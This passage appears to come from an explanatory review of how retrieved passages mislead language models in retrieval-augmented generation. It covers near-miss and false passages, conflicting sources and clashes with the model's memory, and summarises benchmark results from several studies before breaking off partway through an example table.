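A score of 0.9 means the model has a 90% chance of answering when it should decline. Computing the score takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt, without writing anything. But the score is also high when the model answers from memory, even if the passage had no influence. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question, since the model's memory is the same for all of them.

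The score also predicted harm when the gold passage was present. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, adding a passage that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while adding one that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost the least from high-scoring passages, but its accuracy still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

In one of their examples, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage gives the answer as *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the experiment, says it is a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon 3 3B took its answer, *Smokey and the Bandit II*, from the passage that said it was wrong.

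Amiraz and colleagues argue that distraction is a property of the passage itself, because different models tend to rank passages in a similar order. That seems right for the ranking but not for the strength of the effect, since the misconception passage scored 0.97 with Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B.

### Why better retrieval brings in more near misses

A better retriever ranks obviously off-topic passages lower, so the wrong passages that remain near the top are the ones that most resemble an answer. That resemblance can then mislead the language model too.

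Amiraz and colleagues found that among passages without the answer, the highest-ranked were the most distracting on average. Adding a reranker made such passages in the top five positions even more distracting. Ordinary search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method they tried, including several that used passages written to mislead.

Training the retriever to reject passages that only look relevant didn't solve the problem in a 2024 study by Cuconasu and colleagues. Llama 2 scored 40.7% when given the gold passage and a distracting passage chosen by that retriever, slightly worse than the 42.8% it scored when an ordinary retriever chose the distracting passage.

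A better retriever is still useful because it finds the gold passage more often. Returning fewer passages does not necessarily help. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested questions that require combining several passages. A single distractor cut an older generator's performance on two-step questions by more than 26%. Yet when they retrieved exactly as many passages as each question needed, 12.8% of answers matched the reference, compared with 14.1% when they always retrieved five. The shorter lists left out distractors, but also useful passages that the retriever had ranked too low.

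Passages that nearly fit the question can also lead a model to give a wrong answer with high certainty. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty by how many answer options remained plausible under the model. Accuracy and certainty usually rose together, but not when the retrieved text was irrelevant or noisy, and retrieving more passages could produce more confident errors.

### True but out of scope, or simply false

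The passages in these experiments differ from each other in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm comes from describing the wrong case. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, built a closer comparison in October 2026. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions comes with three short passages. One question asks for the minimum wage in Nebraska on 1 January 1997:

- The gold passage gives the correct rate, 4.25 dollars an hour, for that date.
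- The near-miss passage gives 5.15 dollars for 1 January 1998, which is also true.
- The false passage gives 5.15 dollars for 1 January 1997.

The near miss and the false passage support the same wrong option, so any difference in their effect comes from the passages, not from how tempting the answer is. The remaining options are two more wrong values and "insufficient information". Other questions vary the place or the entity, for example by using two Ohio townships that are both called Adams.

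Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models without telling them how to use the passages. For each model, they used only the 388 to 512 questions it had answered correctly without any passage. If the model then chose the wrong value, the passage had changed its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed in this way. The columns with a gold passage leave out the few questions that a model got wrong with the gold passage alone.

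| Model | Near miss alone | False passage alone | Near miss and gold, both orders | Gold first, then false | False first, then gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3 | 63.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.6 | 85.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 | 77.8 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4 | 77.9 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 35.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.8 | 76.7 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 30.3 |
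| **Mean** | **29.3** | **75.4** | **0.9** | **3.9** | **38.1** |

Given the near miss alone, the models changed a mean of 29.3% of their correct answers to its wrong value, or 20.6% if OLMo 2 is excluded. Given the false passage, they changed 75.4%, and larger Qwen3 models did so more often than smaller ones.

The gold passage almost cancelled the effect of the near miss because the two passages can both be true. Nebraska's rate can be 4.25 dollars in 1997 and 5.15 dollars in 1998. The gold and false passages, however, give different rates for the same date, and nothing in the prompt shows which is right. Averaged over both orders, models chose the false value 21.0% of the time, even though they had known the correct one without help.

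Models chose the false passage's value far more often when that passage came first (38.1% of cases) than when the gold passage did (3.9%). This could matter in a system that lists passages by rank, if a false one ranks highest. The cause is unclear because the prompt put the question before the passages, so the first passage was also the closest to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question last, and their models did best when the gold passage came just before it. Both results would make sense if models favour the passage nearest the question.

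Some of the answers that models got right without passages must have been lucky guesses, which are easy to change. To screen out guesses, Wang and colleagues took 200 of the questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under three different orders of the options. On these, the near-miss passage changed 17.6% of answers and the false passage changed 57.9%. Excluding OLMo 2, the near-miss passage changed 9.5%.

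Guessing may also explain why the results vary so much by type of question. The near miss moved 7.6% of answers in one set of questions about places, and 73.6% in the set about entities that share a name. Without passages, the models had answered most of the first set correctly, but only between 42 and 73 of the 192 questions in the second, where picking at random among the four values would give about 48. The same-name questions come closest to the Alder Road mistake, but they mostly show how a near miss affects a model that doesn't know the answer, as is usually the case when a system reads private documents.

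The 0.9% figure looks much smaller than the 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues measured with the gold passage present. They used longer passages, selected the most distracting ones, and had the models write free answers. In MisleadQA, each passage is a single claim that states its own date, place or entity, and the gold passage nearly repeats the question's wording. Few retrieved passages are this easy to match, so 0.9% is probably close to a best case.

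### Noticing the mismatch and acting on it

A model might follow a near miss because it fails to notice that the passage is about a different year or town. Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 of the questions by asking the models, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to the case in the question. The models recognised every gold passage as applicable, but they recognised only 62.4% of the near misses as out of scope, even though every near miss stated its scope.

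Recognizing that a near miss was out of scope made models less likely to take its value, but didn't always prevent it. On questions they had answered correctly without passages, models took the near miss's value 66.1% of the time when they had judged the passage applicable and 20.3% of the time when they had correctly judged it out of scope. OLMo 2 again raised the latter average, with a rate of 62.3%, while the other models ranged from 6.9% to 18.8%. Gemma 3 12B was the best judge, rejecting 194 of the 200 near misses, yet it chose the wrong value on 13 of the 99 questions where it had rejected the passage and had known the answer.

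The models made these judgments and gave their answers in separate requests. A model that can spot a wrong date when asked about it may not check the date while answering. All the models had to reply with a single letter, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which would have let them reason first. A model might well do better if it wrote "this passage is about 1998" before answering, but the experiment didn't test that.

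### What an instruction gained and cost

Wang and colleagues then added what they call a context-faithful instruction. It told models to answer only from passages about the exact case in the question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "insufficient information" if the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. Each cell gives the percentage of responses before and after the instruction:

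| Passages | Correct value | Near miss's or false passage's value | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 98.7 → 91.3 | 0.6 → 3.1 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| Near miss alone | 56.8 → 7.0 | 29.3 → 15.1 | 12.2 → 77.9 |
| False alone | 17.9 → 13.9 | 75.4 → 69.4 | 6.4 → 13.2 |
| Near miss and gold | 98.8 → 93.8 | 0.9 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| False and gold | 77.1 → 42.3 | 21.0 → 12.6 | 1.7 → 44.5 |

When the only passage they had was a near miss, the models used its value about half as often on average. The rate fell from 20.6% to 5.5% across the five models other than OLMo 2, but only from 72.8% to 62.6% for OLMo 2.

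The instruction also removed most of the correct answers in that row. The near-miss passage doesn't support the correct value, so those answers came from memory or guessing. Whether losing them matters depends on what the user wants.

The drop in accuracy when models received only the gold passage is harder to defend, because they had everything they needed. They rarely declined to answer and chose wrong options for most of the questions they lost, so excess caution doesn't explain most of the drop. Accuracy fell furthest for Qwen3 8B and 14B, to 77.9% and 81.3%, while the other four models stayed above 93%.

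When the gold and false passages conflicted, the instruction was to withhold an answer. Gemma 3 12B did so 99.4% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 7.2%. The instruction changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these results which part of it helped or hurt. The results do show why a lower rate of misled answers should be reported with the rates of correct and withheld answers.

### Length as a separate cause

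Adding passages also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can hurt performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short maths, coding and multiple-choice problems into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They also asked the models to recite the evidence, to check that the models could still find it.

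When Du and colleagues added essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the material for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task for both Llama and Mistral 7B. Llama's accuracy fell by 48% on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list.

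Du and colleagues next masked the filler, so the model processed only the words in the short version, but with a large gap in their position numbers. Llama's accuracy dropped from 97% to 47% on the addition task and from 62.8% to 41.7% on the multiple-choice problems. The problem remained when the evidence was right next to the question, with the blank spaces in front of both. They link the problem to earlier findings that training biases models towards certain positions.

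Blank spaces affected larger commercial models of the time less. GPT-4o's score did not drop on the addition task and fell by at most 8.5 points on maths, while Gemini 2.0's maths score rose. Having the model copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt also helped. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%. However, a model that copies similar but wrong evidence would carry the mistake into the short prompt.

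Prompt length can't explain the results with a single added sentence or a one-line passage, but it is a serious alternative explanation when a system puts whole documents in the prompt. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MUDDLE* with newer commercial models and 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. They gave each model the source document alone or with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each. The added documents were either on a similar topic, with checks to exclude any that gave the answer, or had been chosen as similar-topic documents for unrelated questions, so the two kinds were about equally long.

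GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly with the source alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents and 70.7% with four similar ones. Grok 4.3 fell from 74.4% with the source alone to 70.7% with unrelated documents and 68.2% with similar ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash barely changed, and did slightly better with the four similar documents (72.6%) than with the unrelated ones (71.1%). The gap between similar and unrelated documents was clearest for GPT-5 mini, and it was statistically significant for that model when Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four documents.

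Adding four unrelated documents roughly tripled the prompt's length and lowered these models' scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points, far less than Llama 3.1 8B lost to blank spaces. The comparison is loose because the source documents were already long, so the starting scores already reflect any harm from their length. The similar documents also contained slightly more text than the unrelated ones. Each score comes from a single run, so a gap of two or three points could easily change in a repeat.

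## Passages that contradict each other

The smooth answer to the library question also hid a disagreement. Passage C, from a local newspaper, gives September 2024 for the reopening, and Passage D, from a council newsletter, gives November. Both describe the right building, so filtering out near misses doesn't help. A model that receives both passages can respond in at least five ways:

- Pick one silently: "It reopened in September 2024."
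- Blend them into a claim that neither makes: "It reopened around October 2024."
- Invent a reconciliation: "It partly reopened in September, with a full reopening in November."
- Report the disagreement: "A newspaper gives September 2024 and a council newsletter gives November."
- Withhold: "The passages don't settle when it reopened."

If the model silently chooses one passage's date, a checker that looks for any supporting passage will accept the answer, and the user never learns about the newsletter. No passage supports the October date or the two-stage story. Reporting the disagreement and withholding an answer are both faithful to the passages, but reporting it gives the user both months to follow up. The model could also make a weaker claim that follows from either passage, such as "The library had reopened by the end of November 2024", which is enough for someone who only wants to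 return a book.

### Why the right response depends on the cause

No single response suits every disagreement, according to Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*. They sort the search results for a question into five categories and set out how a model should respond to each:

| Category | Example question | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
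| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source |

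Answers are complementary if one person could reasonably accept all of them. For example, one airport can be the largest by land area while another handles the most passengers. Ambiguous questions can also have complementary answers. In police work, "CI" can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector, so passages that explain it differently don't contradict each other.

The two opening months given for the library could fit several of these categories. The newspaper may have made a mistake or printed a planned date that later slipped. Both months could also be right if the lending desk opened before the reading rooms. The two-stage answer treats the months as complementary information, but nothing in the passages shows that they are.

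Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark, CONFLICTS, from 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two trained annotators labelled each question separately and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict for 161 questions, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions or research for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for 5. The researchers count every category except the first as a conflict, which puts the share of questions with conflicts at 65%. Without the complementary answers, which are compatible, the share is 40%. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary searches produce them. Five cases are also too few to show much about misinformation.

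In one study, five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, responded in the expected way to 59.4% to 68.3% of the questions when given a standard RAG prompt. Yet on average the search results supported 90.5% to 98.5% of the factual sentences in an answer. An answer can therefore handle a disagreement between passages badly even when the search results support each of its sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge model for these scores, and its judgments of response style matched human ones in 89 of 100 sampled cases.

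Questions on which sources reported conflicting opinions or research were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before it answered, responded as expected to only 36.2% of them, compared with 83.3% of questions with complementary answers. In the failures that Cattan and colleagues read, it gave only one view or heavily favoured one. It also wrongly expressed doubt when the sources agreed or when the newer source had replaced the older one.

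The models did much better when the prompt named the correct category, with 87.6% to 90.6% of responses as expected. But even the best model identified the category correctly for only 65.3% of questions. Having a model predict the category before answering still helped overall. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, this raised the score on contested questions from 36.2% to 73.3% but lowered the score on questions without a conflict from 78.4% to 74.7%.

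### How often search results disagree

About a quarter of clear factual questions bring back conflicting results from Google, as Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) found in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset, AmbigQA, had labelled unambiguous, and retrieved up to ten results for each. Their dataset, QACC, records what human annotators found in those results. If $a_i$ is the answer that a reader would give from result $i$ alone, a question has conflicting results when

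$$a_i \neq a_j \quad \text{for some } i \text{ and } j$$

For example, the results for "When did Kendrick Lamar's first album come out?" suggested July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. Questions with conflicting results had 2.47 different answers on average. At least half of the results supported the same answer for only 29% of these questions, so counting votes would often have produced no majority.

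This definition covers more than logical contradiction, because two different answers may both be true. The annotators also worked from Google's short snippets, and Cattan and colleagues found that these often leave out details that would explain the difference. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. The share of outright contradictions is therefore probably below 25%. Only one annotator labelled each question. When a researcher relabelled 50 of them, the new labels agreed moderately well with the originals on whether a conflict existed (a kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

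Ambiguous questions produce conflicts more often. *ConflictRAG* (2026), which describes a system for detecting and resolving conflicts, reports them for about 68% of 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The 25% figure came from a different detection method, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

Models did worse on the QACC questions with conflicts. GPT-4o-mini's answers exactly matched the reference on 54.1% of questions without a conflict and 42.5% of those with one. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 53.1% and 35.8%. Question type may explain some of the drop, because "how" questions tend to have more complex answers and nearly 40% of them had conflicts, compared with about 20% of "who" questions.

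### Answers that leave out the disagreement

Scoring only the final answer doesn't show whether the model told the user about the other answers in the passages. Kurfali and Östling (2025) tested this in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* by hiding three mutually exclusive facts in long documents and asking models about them. The models almost always chose one and stated it confidently.

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports how models responded to texts containing two conflicting answers. With texts of about 1,000 words, almost every response gave one answer without mentioning the other. With texts of about 25,000 words, some models missed both answers more often. The prompt told the models to reply with only a full name, which left no room for a caveat. Without that instruction, they reported more of the contradictions but still did not report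 a large majority of them.

Real questions often have several answers, only some of which conflict. In *Consensus or Conflict?*, Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) give the example of aspartame, where sources may agree on some effects but disagree about whether it raises the risk of cancer. A good answer needs to say which effects are in dispute. The researchers built 677 questions from fact-checking datasets on climate and health, 269 of them with conflicting answers, and tested eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models usually gave answers that were in the passages, but they left others out and struggled to tell which answers conflicted.

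### Measuring contested claims with ConflictScore

Many faithfulness scores treat the retrieved passages as one body of evidence and accept a claim if any passage supports it. They would give "It reopened in September" full marks even if another passage contradicted it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each claim with each passage separately. A model splits the answer into claims, then labels each passage as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is contested if at least one passage supports it and at least one contradicts it.

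There are two measures, and lower is better for both. For an answer with $n$ claims, let $s_i$ be the number of passages that support claim $i$ and $c_i$ the number that contradict it. ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims that are contested:

$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{\text{number of claims with } s_i > 0 \text{ and } c_i > 0}{n}$$

ConflictScore-Ratio is the average share of relevant passages that contradict a claim:

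$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{s_i+c_i}$$

Consider the answer "The Alder Street library closed for repairs in March 2024. It reopened in September 2024."

| Claim | Supporting passages | Contradicting passages | Contested? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It closed for repairs in March 2024 | A | None | No | 0/1 = 0 |
| It reopened in September 2024 | C | D | Yes | 1/2 = 0.5 |

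One of the two claims is contested, so CS-C is 0.5. CS-R is the average of the two claims' ratios, (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. If the search had returned two more pages that gave November, the second claim's ratio would be 0.75 and CS-R would be 0.375, but CS-C would still be 0.5.

Hedging can lower an answer's score, because a passage counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated. It replied that this was strongly recommended for everyone, but some of the documents it had retrieved contradicted the reply by describing exceptions. If the reply had recommended vaccination in general but made exceptions for severe allergies and pregnancy, each document would have supported part of it and none would have contradicted it.

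The same rule could give a low ConflictScore to an invented reconciliation. Suppose the model keeps "It partly reopened in September and fully reopened in November" as one claim. Passages C and D each support a different part of it, so the claim could easily count as uncontested. A low score therefore doesn't show that an answer is faithful.

To test current models, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues took 100 contested yes-or-no questions with web passages on both sides. They turned each into a request for a three-paragraph report on the question's main subject. One prompt made no mention of conflict, a second asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing claims and noting disagreements. The table gives the average share of contested claims:

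| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Under every prompt, about half of the claims were contested, but the passages were rarely split evenly. GPT-5.4-Mini's average ratio with the plain prompt was 0.146. Even if the contested claims accounted for all of that, their average ratio would be about 0.28, so roughly seven in ten relevant passages supported a typical contested claim. The models mostly wrote what most of the passages supported and left out the minority view.

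Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may partly explain why the detailed rules didn't help more, though they call the results suggestive. A model that follows these rules may write "One study reports a benefit, and another reports none". If the scoring model splits this into two claims, each can count as contested even though the sentence describes the disagreement well. Spotting a contested claim is more reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 93% of 2,293 labelled cases.

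They also gave the conflict labels back to a model and asked it to answer again. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat misleading claims, this raised the accuracy of four models by 1.0 to 4.1 points over ordinary RAG. However, the second answer was sometimes wrong when the first had been correct. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that the law covers only importing and selling it. It then changed its answer because several documents stated that chewing it was illegal.

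### What decides which passage wins

Both the number of passages supporting an answer and the source they name influence which answer a model chooses. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated these influences in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They invented all the facts and sources so that the models could not favour either side from memory.

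Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or other entity. The tables differed in one value, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values by giving a letter. Schuster and colleagues first recorded the probability of each letter with no sources named. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured the change:

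$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

If naming a government agency as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raised the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.62 (invented figures), the source preference would be 0.12. The researchers ran 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first table or the first letter.

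All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

Repetition could reverse this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media sources. When two different users each had a copy of the same table, all 13 models switched to the social media value, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The repeated table seemed to matter more than the second user, whose support could have been a sensible reason to switch. When both users' names stood above a single copy, the models kept to the government value and the average shift was only 6.2 points. When one user's table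 appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points, although the second copy added no evidence.

The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. This matters for web search, where many sites may copy the same press release or rumour. Removing exact copies is easy, but pages often repeat a claim in different words. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but did not reliably restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect in Gemma 3 4B by up to 79.2%.

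In this forced-choice design, the models couldn't reason first, write a sentence or report both values, so the results show which passage they favored but not what they would tell a user. Schuster and colleagues partly addressed this by adding the option "Can't be answered", which was the best choice when neither table had a source. Without sources, eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59.4%. Naming the sources changed the probability only slightly for most models. Adding the option left the ranking of sources the same for 11 of the 13 models, so the ranking doesn't depend on having just two options.

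Favouring official sources doesn't guarantee better answers, though it isn't clearly a fault. In a small test on QACC, Liu, Ning and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only results from trusted sources. Its score for word overlap with the reference answers fell from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicts, and from 70.1 to 63.6 on the others. QACC's annotators most often chose an answer because most of the results supported it. They also relied on the source and on common sense, and less often on the date.

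The format of conflicting evidence can also affect how well a model answers. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) combined ordinary text with facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as short triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". Qwen3 8B scored 86.0 for word overlap when the evidence agreed, 76.2 when the conflict came from the text, and 21.9 when it came from the triples.

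### Contradictions that take several steps to see

September and November are easy to compare because both passages name a month for the same event. Other contradictions appear only when a reader combines several facts. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) gives an example from Brazilian geography. One set of facts places the municipality of Novo Jardim in the state of Tocantins. In the other set, Tocantins borders Mato Grosso, which contains Novo Jardim. Neither fact in the second set looks wrong alone, but together they put the municipality in a neighbouring state.

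MAGIC contains 1,080 pairs of passages with one to four such conflicts. To make them, Lee and colleagues took groups of connected facts from a knowledge graph, had a model alter some of them, filtered the results by hand and turned both versions into prose. In 588 of the pairs, finding the contradiction requires linking two or more facts. They then asked five models, step by step, to find the contradictions, and people scored the replies:

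| Model | Detected a conflict | Located every conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9% | 37.9% |
| o1 | 68.1% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.9% | 17.4% |

In MAGIC, models had more trouble detecting and locating conflicts that required several steps of reasoning. When a pair of passages contained more conflicts, models noticed more easily that something was wrong but had more trouble finding every conflict. An earlier test, *Who's Who* (2024), similarly found that models did better on questions with more conflicting answers. A single small contradiction may therefore be the easiest to miss. In MAGIC, detection and location scores also fell as the passages grew longer, and location scores fell more steeply.

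Every pair in MAGIC contains a conflict, so a model that always reported one would get a perfect detection score. The location score is therefore more informative. Lee and colleagues note that Llama reported too many conflicts, while o1 often decided there was none in unclear cases. Nachshoni and colleagues found that even strong models flagged conflicts where none existed.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do better. But detection was easier in this task than in ordinary RAG, because the prompt told the models to look for contradictions and led them through the search. A model answering a user's question usually isn't told to look for contradictions. When Lee and colleagues tried a plain yes-or-no prompt on two of the models, both scored lower.

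### Blended and falsely reconciled answers

There are clear examples of models inventing reconciliations, but little evidence on how often this happens. In one example, a CONFLICTS question asked about season 5 of *Prison Break*, which premiered on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May. One source wrongly gave 30 May as the release date. A model answered that the season "premiered" on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, with a citation for each date. Each statement matches its source, but the two verbs make the dates look like separate events, much as "partly" and "full" did in the library answer.

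Nachshoni and colleagues also found this kind of error when they read a sample of failed answers. Some models gave one answer without mentioning the conflict, some wrongly tried to reconcile contradictory information, and others declined to answer. This is good evidence that strong models in 2025 invented reconciliations when the passages came from real articles.

Work on people who share a name shows blending more clearly. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 shared names from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 entries each, and showed how models can combine true facts about several people into one false biography. A checker that compares each sentence with the sources may accept the whole biography, because every fact is true of someone with that name. *AmbigDocs* (2024) tested models on documents about different entities that share a name and found that the models often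 gave incomplete answers.

These errors are hard to count because most tests don't score them separately. QACC compares a short answer with a reference, so a blend is just marked wrong. CONFLICTS records whether a response followed the expected behaviour, so it groups a false reconciliation with a one-sided answer. Nachshoni and colleagues come closer to separating these errors by scoring pairs of answers. In one of their examples, sources disagree on whether greenhouse gases caused 0.45°C or 0.8°C of warming, and a good response gives both figures and says that they conflict. A response that explained the figures as two stages of warming would get credit for including both but not for identifying the conflict. A response that listed the two figures without comment would get the same scores, even though it contained no invented explanation.

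## Passages that contradict what the model remembers

Retrieved passages can agree with each other but contradict what the model remembers. If a model remembers the council's July 2024 date for the library and the retriever returns only Passage C, the answer faithful to the passage is "September", which is correct if the newspaper is right.

Sometimes the retrieved passage is wrong. In May 2024 a search engine's written answers advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, the first a forum joke and the second a satirical article. A model that ignored those pages and answered from memory would have been correct but unfaithful to them. When passage and memory give incompatible answers, at most one is right. A model will repeat the passage's errors if it always follows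 the passage, but it can't use a correction if it always answers from memory.

### Early findings that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "declared war on Germany" to "declared war on Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and counted how often it then gave the original answer ($p_o$) or the substitute ($p_s$):

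$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The memorization ratio is the number of times a model gives the original answer, divided by the number of times it gives either the original or the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 30 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 20 times, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. For T5, a Google model trained on the question set, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not come up in training. The ratio rose with model size, from under 15% on the training questions for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest.

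Other researchers soon reported the opposite. In a 2022 study described in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024), models given several passages from a good retriever relied almost entirely on those passages.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concluded that the swapping method caused much of the resistance. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" leaves a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, details that still point to the original answer. The researchers instead had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting the wrong answer. When two such passages were the only evidence on questions about particular people, places and works, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

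When one passage supported the model's memory and one opposed it, the ratios rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, but the description fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, whose ratio was below half. The tested model had written the supporting passage itself, so a preference for its own wording may explain part of the rise. The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

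These experiments mostly set a false passage against the model's answer, so a model could do well by ignoring passages altogether. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also tested correct passages against wrong answers, using 1,294 questions and passages altered by varying amounts. GPT-4o gave the passage's wrong value 60.8% of the time when its own answer had been correct, and the passage's correct value 90.3% of the time when its own answer had been wrong. The Claude Opus of that time was misled about half as often (31.3%) and accepted corrections almost as often (90.1%).

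Models followed a passage less often when its value was further from the truth, or when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer. For example, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. It answered 20 mg without a passage and 30 mg with the correct one. When they changed the dose in the passage to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

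### Editing one assertion

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a passage replaces an answer the model already had right. They first asked each question without passages and recorded which ones the model answered correctly. They then took a passage that supported the correct answer and edited one assertion so that the passage supported a chosen wrong answer of the same type. In their example, "The Aster Institute was founded in Northbridge in 1984" became "founded in Southbridge". They then asked the question again with the edited passage in the prompt.

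The misleading rate is the share of previously correct answers that the model replaces with the planted one. Let $K_M$ be the set of questions that model $M$ answered correctly without passages, $\hat{a}_q$ its answer to question $q$ with the edited passage, $a_q^-$ the planted wrong answer and $a_q^*$ the correct one:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{|K_M|} \sum_{q \in K_M} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_q \text{ matches } a_q^- \text{ and not } a_q^*\right]$$

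The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented case with five questions:

| Question | Answer without passages | Answer with the edited passage | In $K_M$? | Adds to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Planted wrong answer | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | Correct | A different wrong answer | Yes | 0 |
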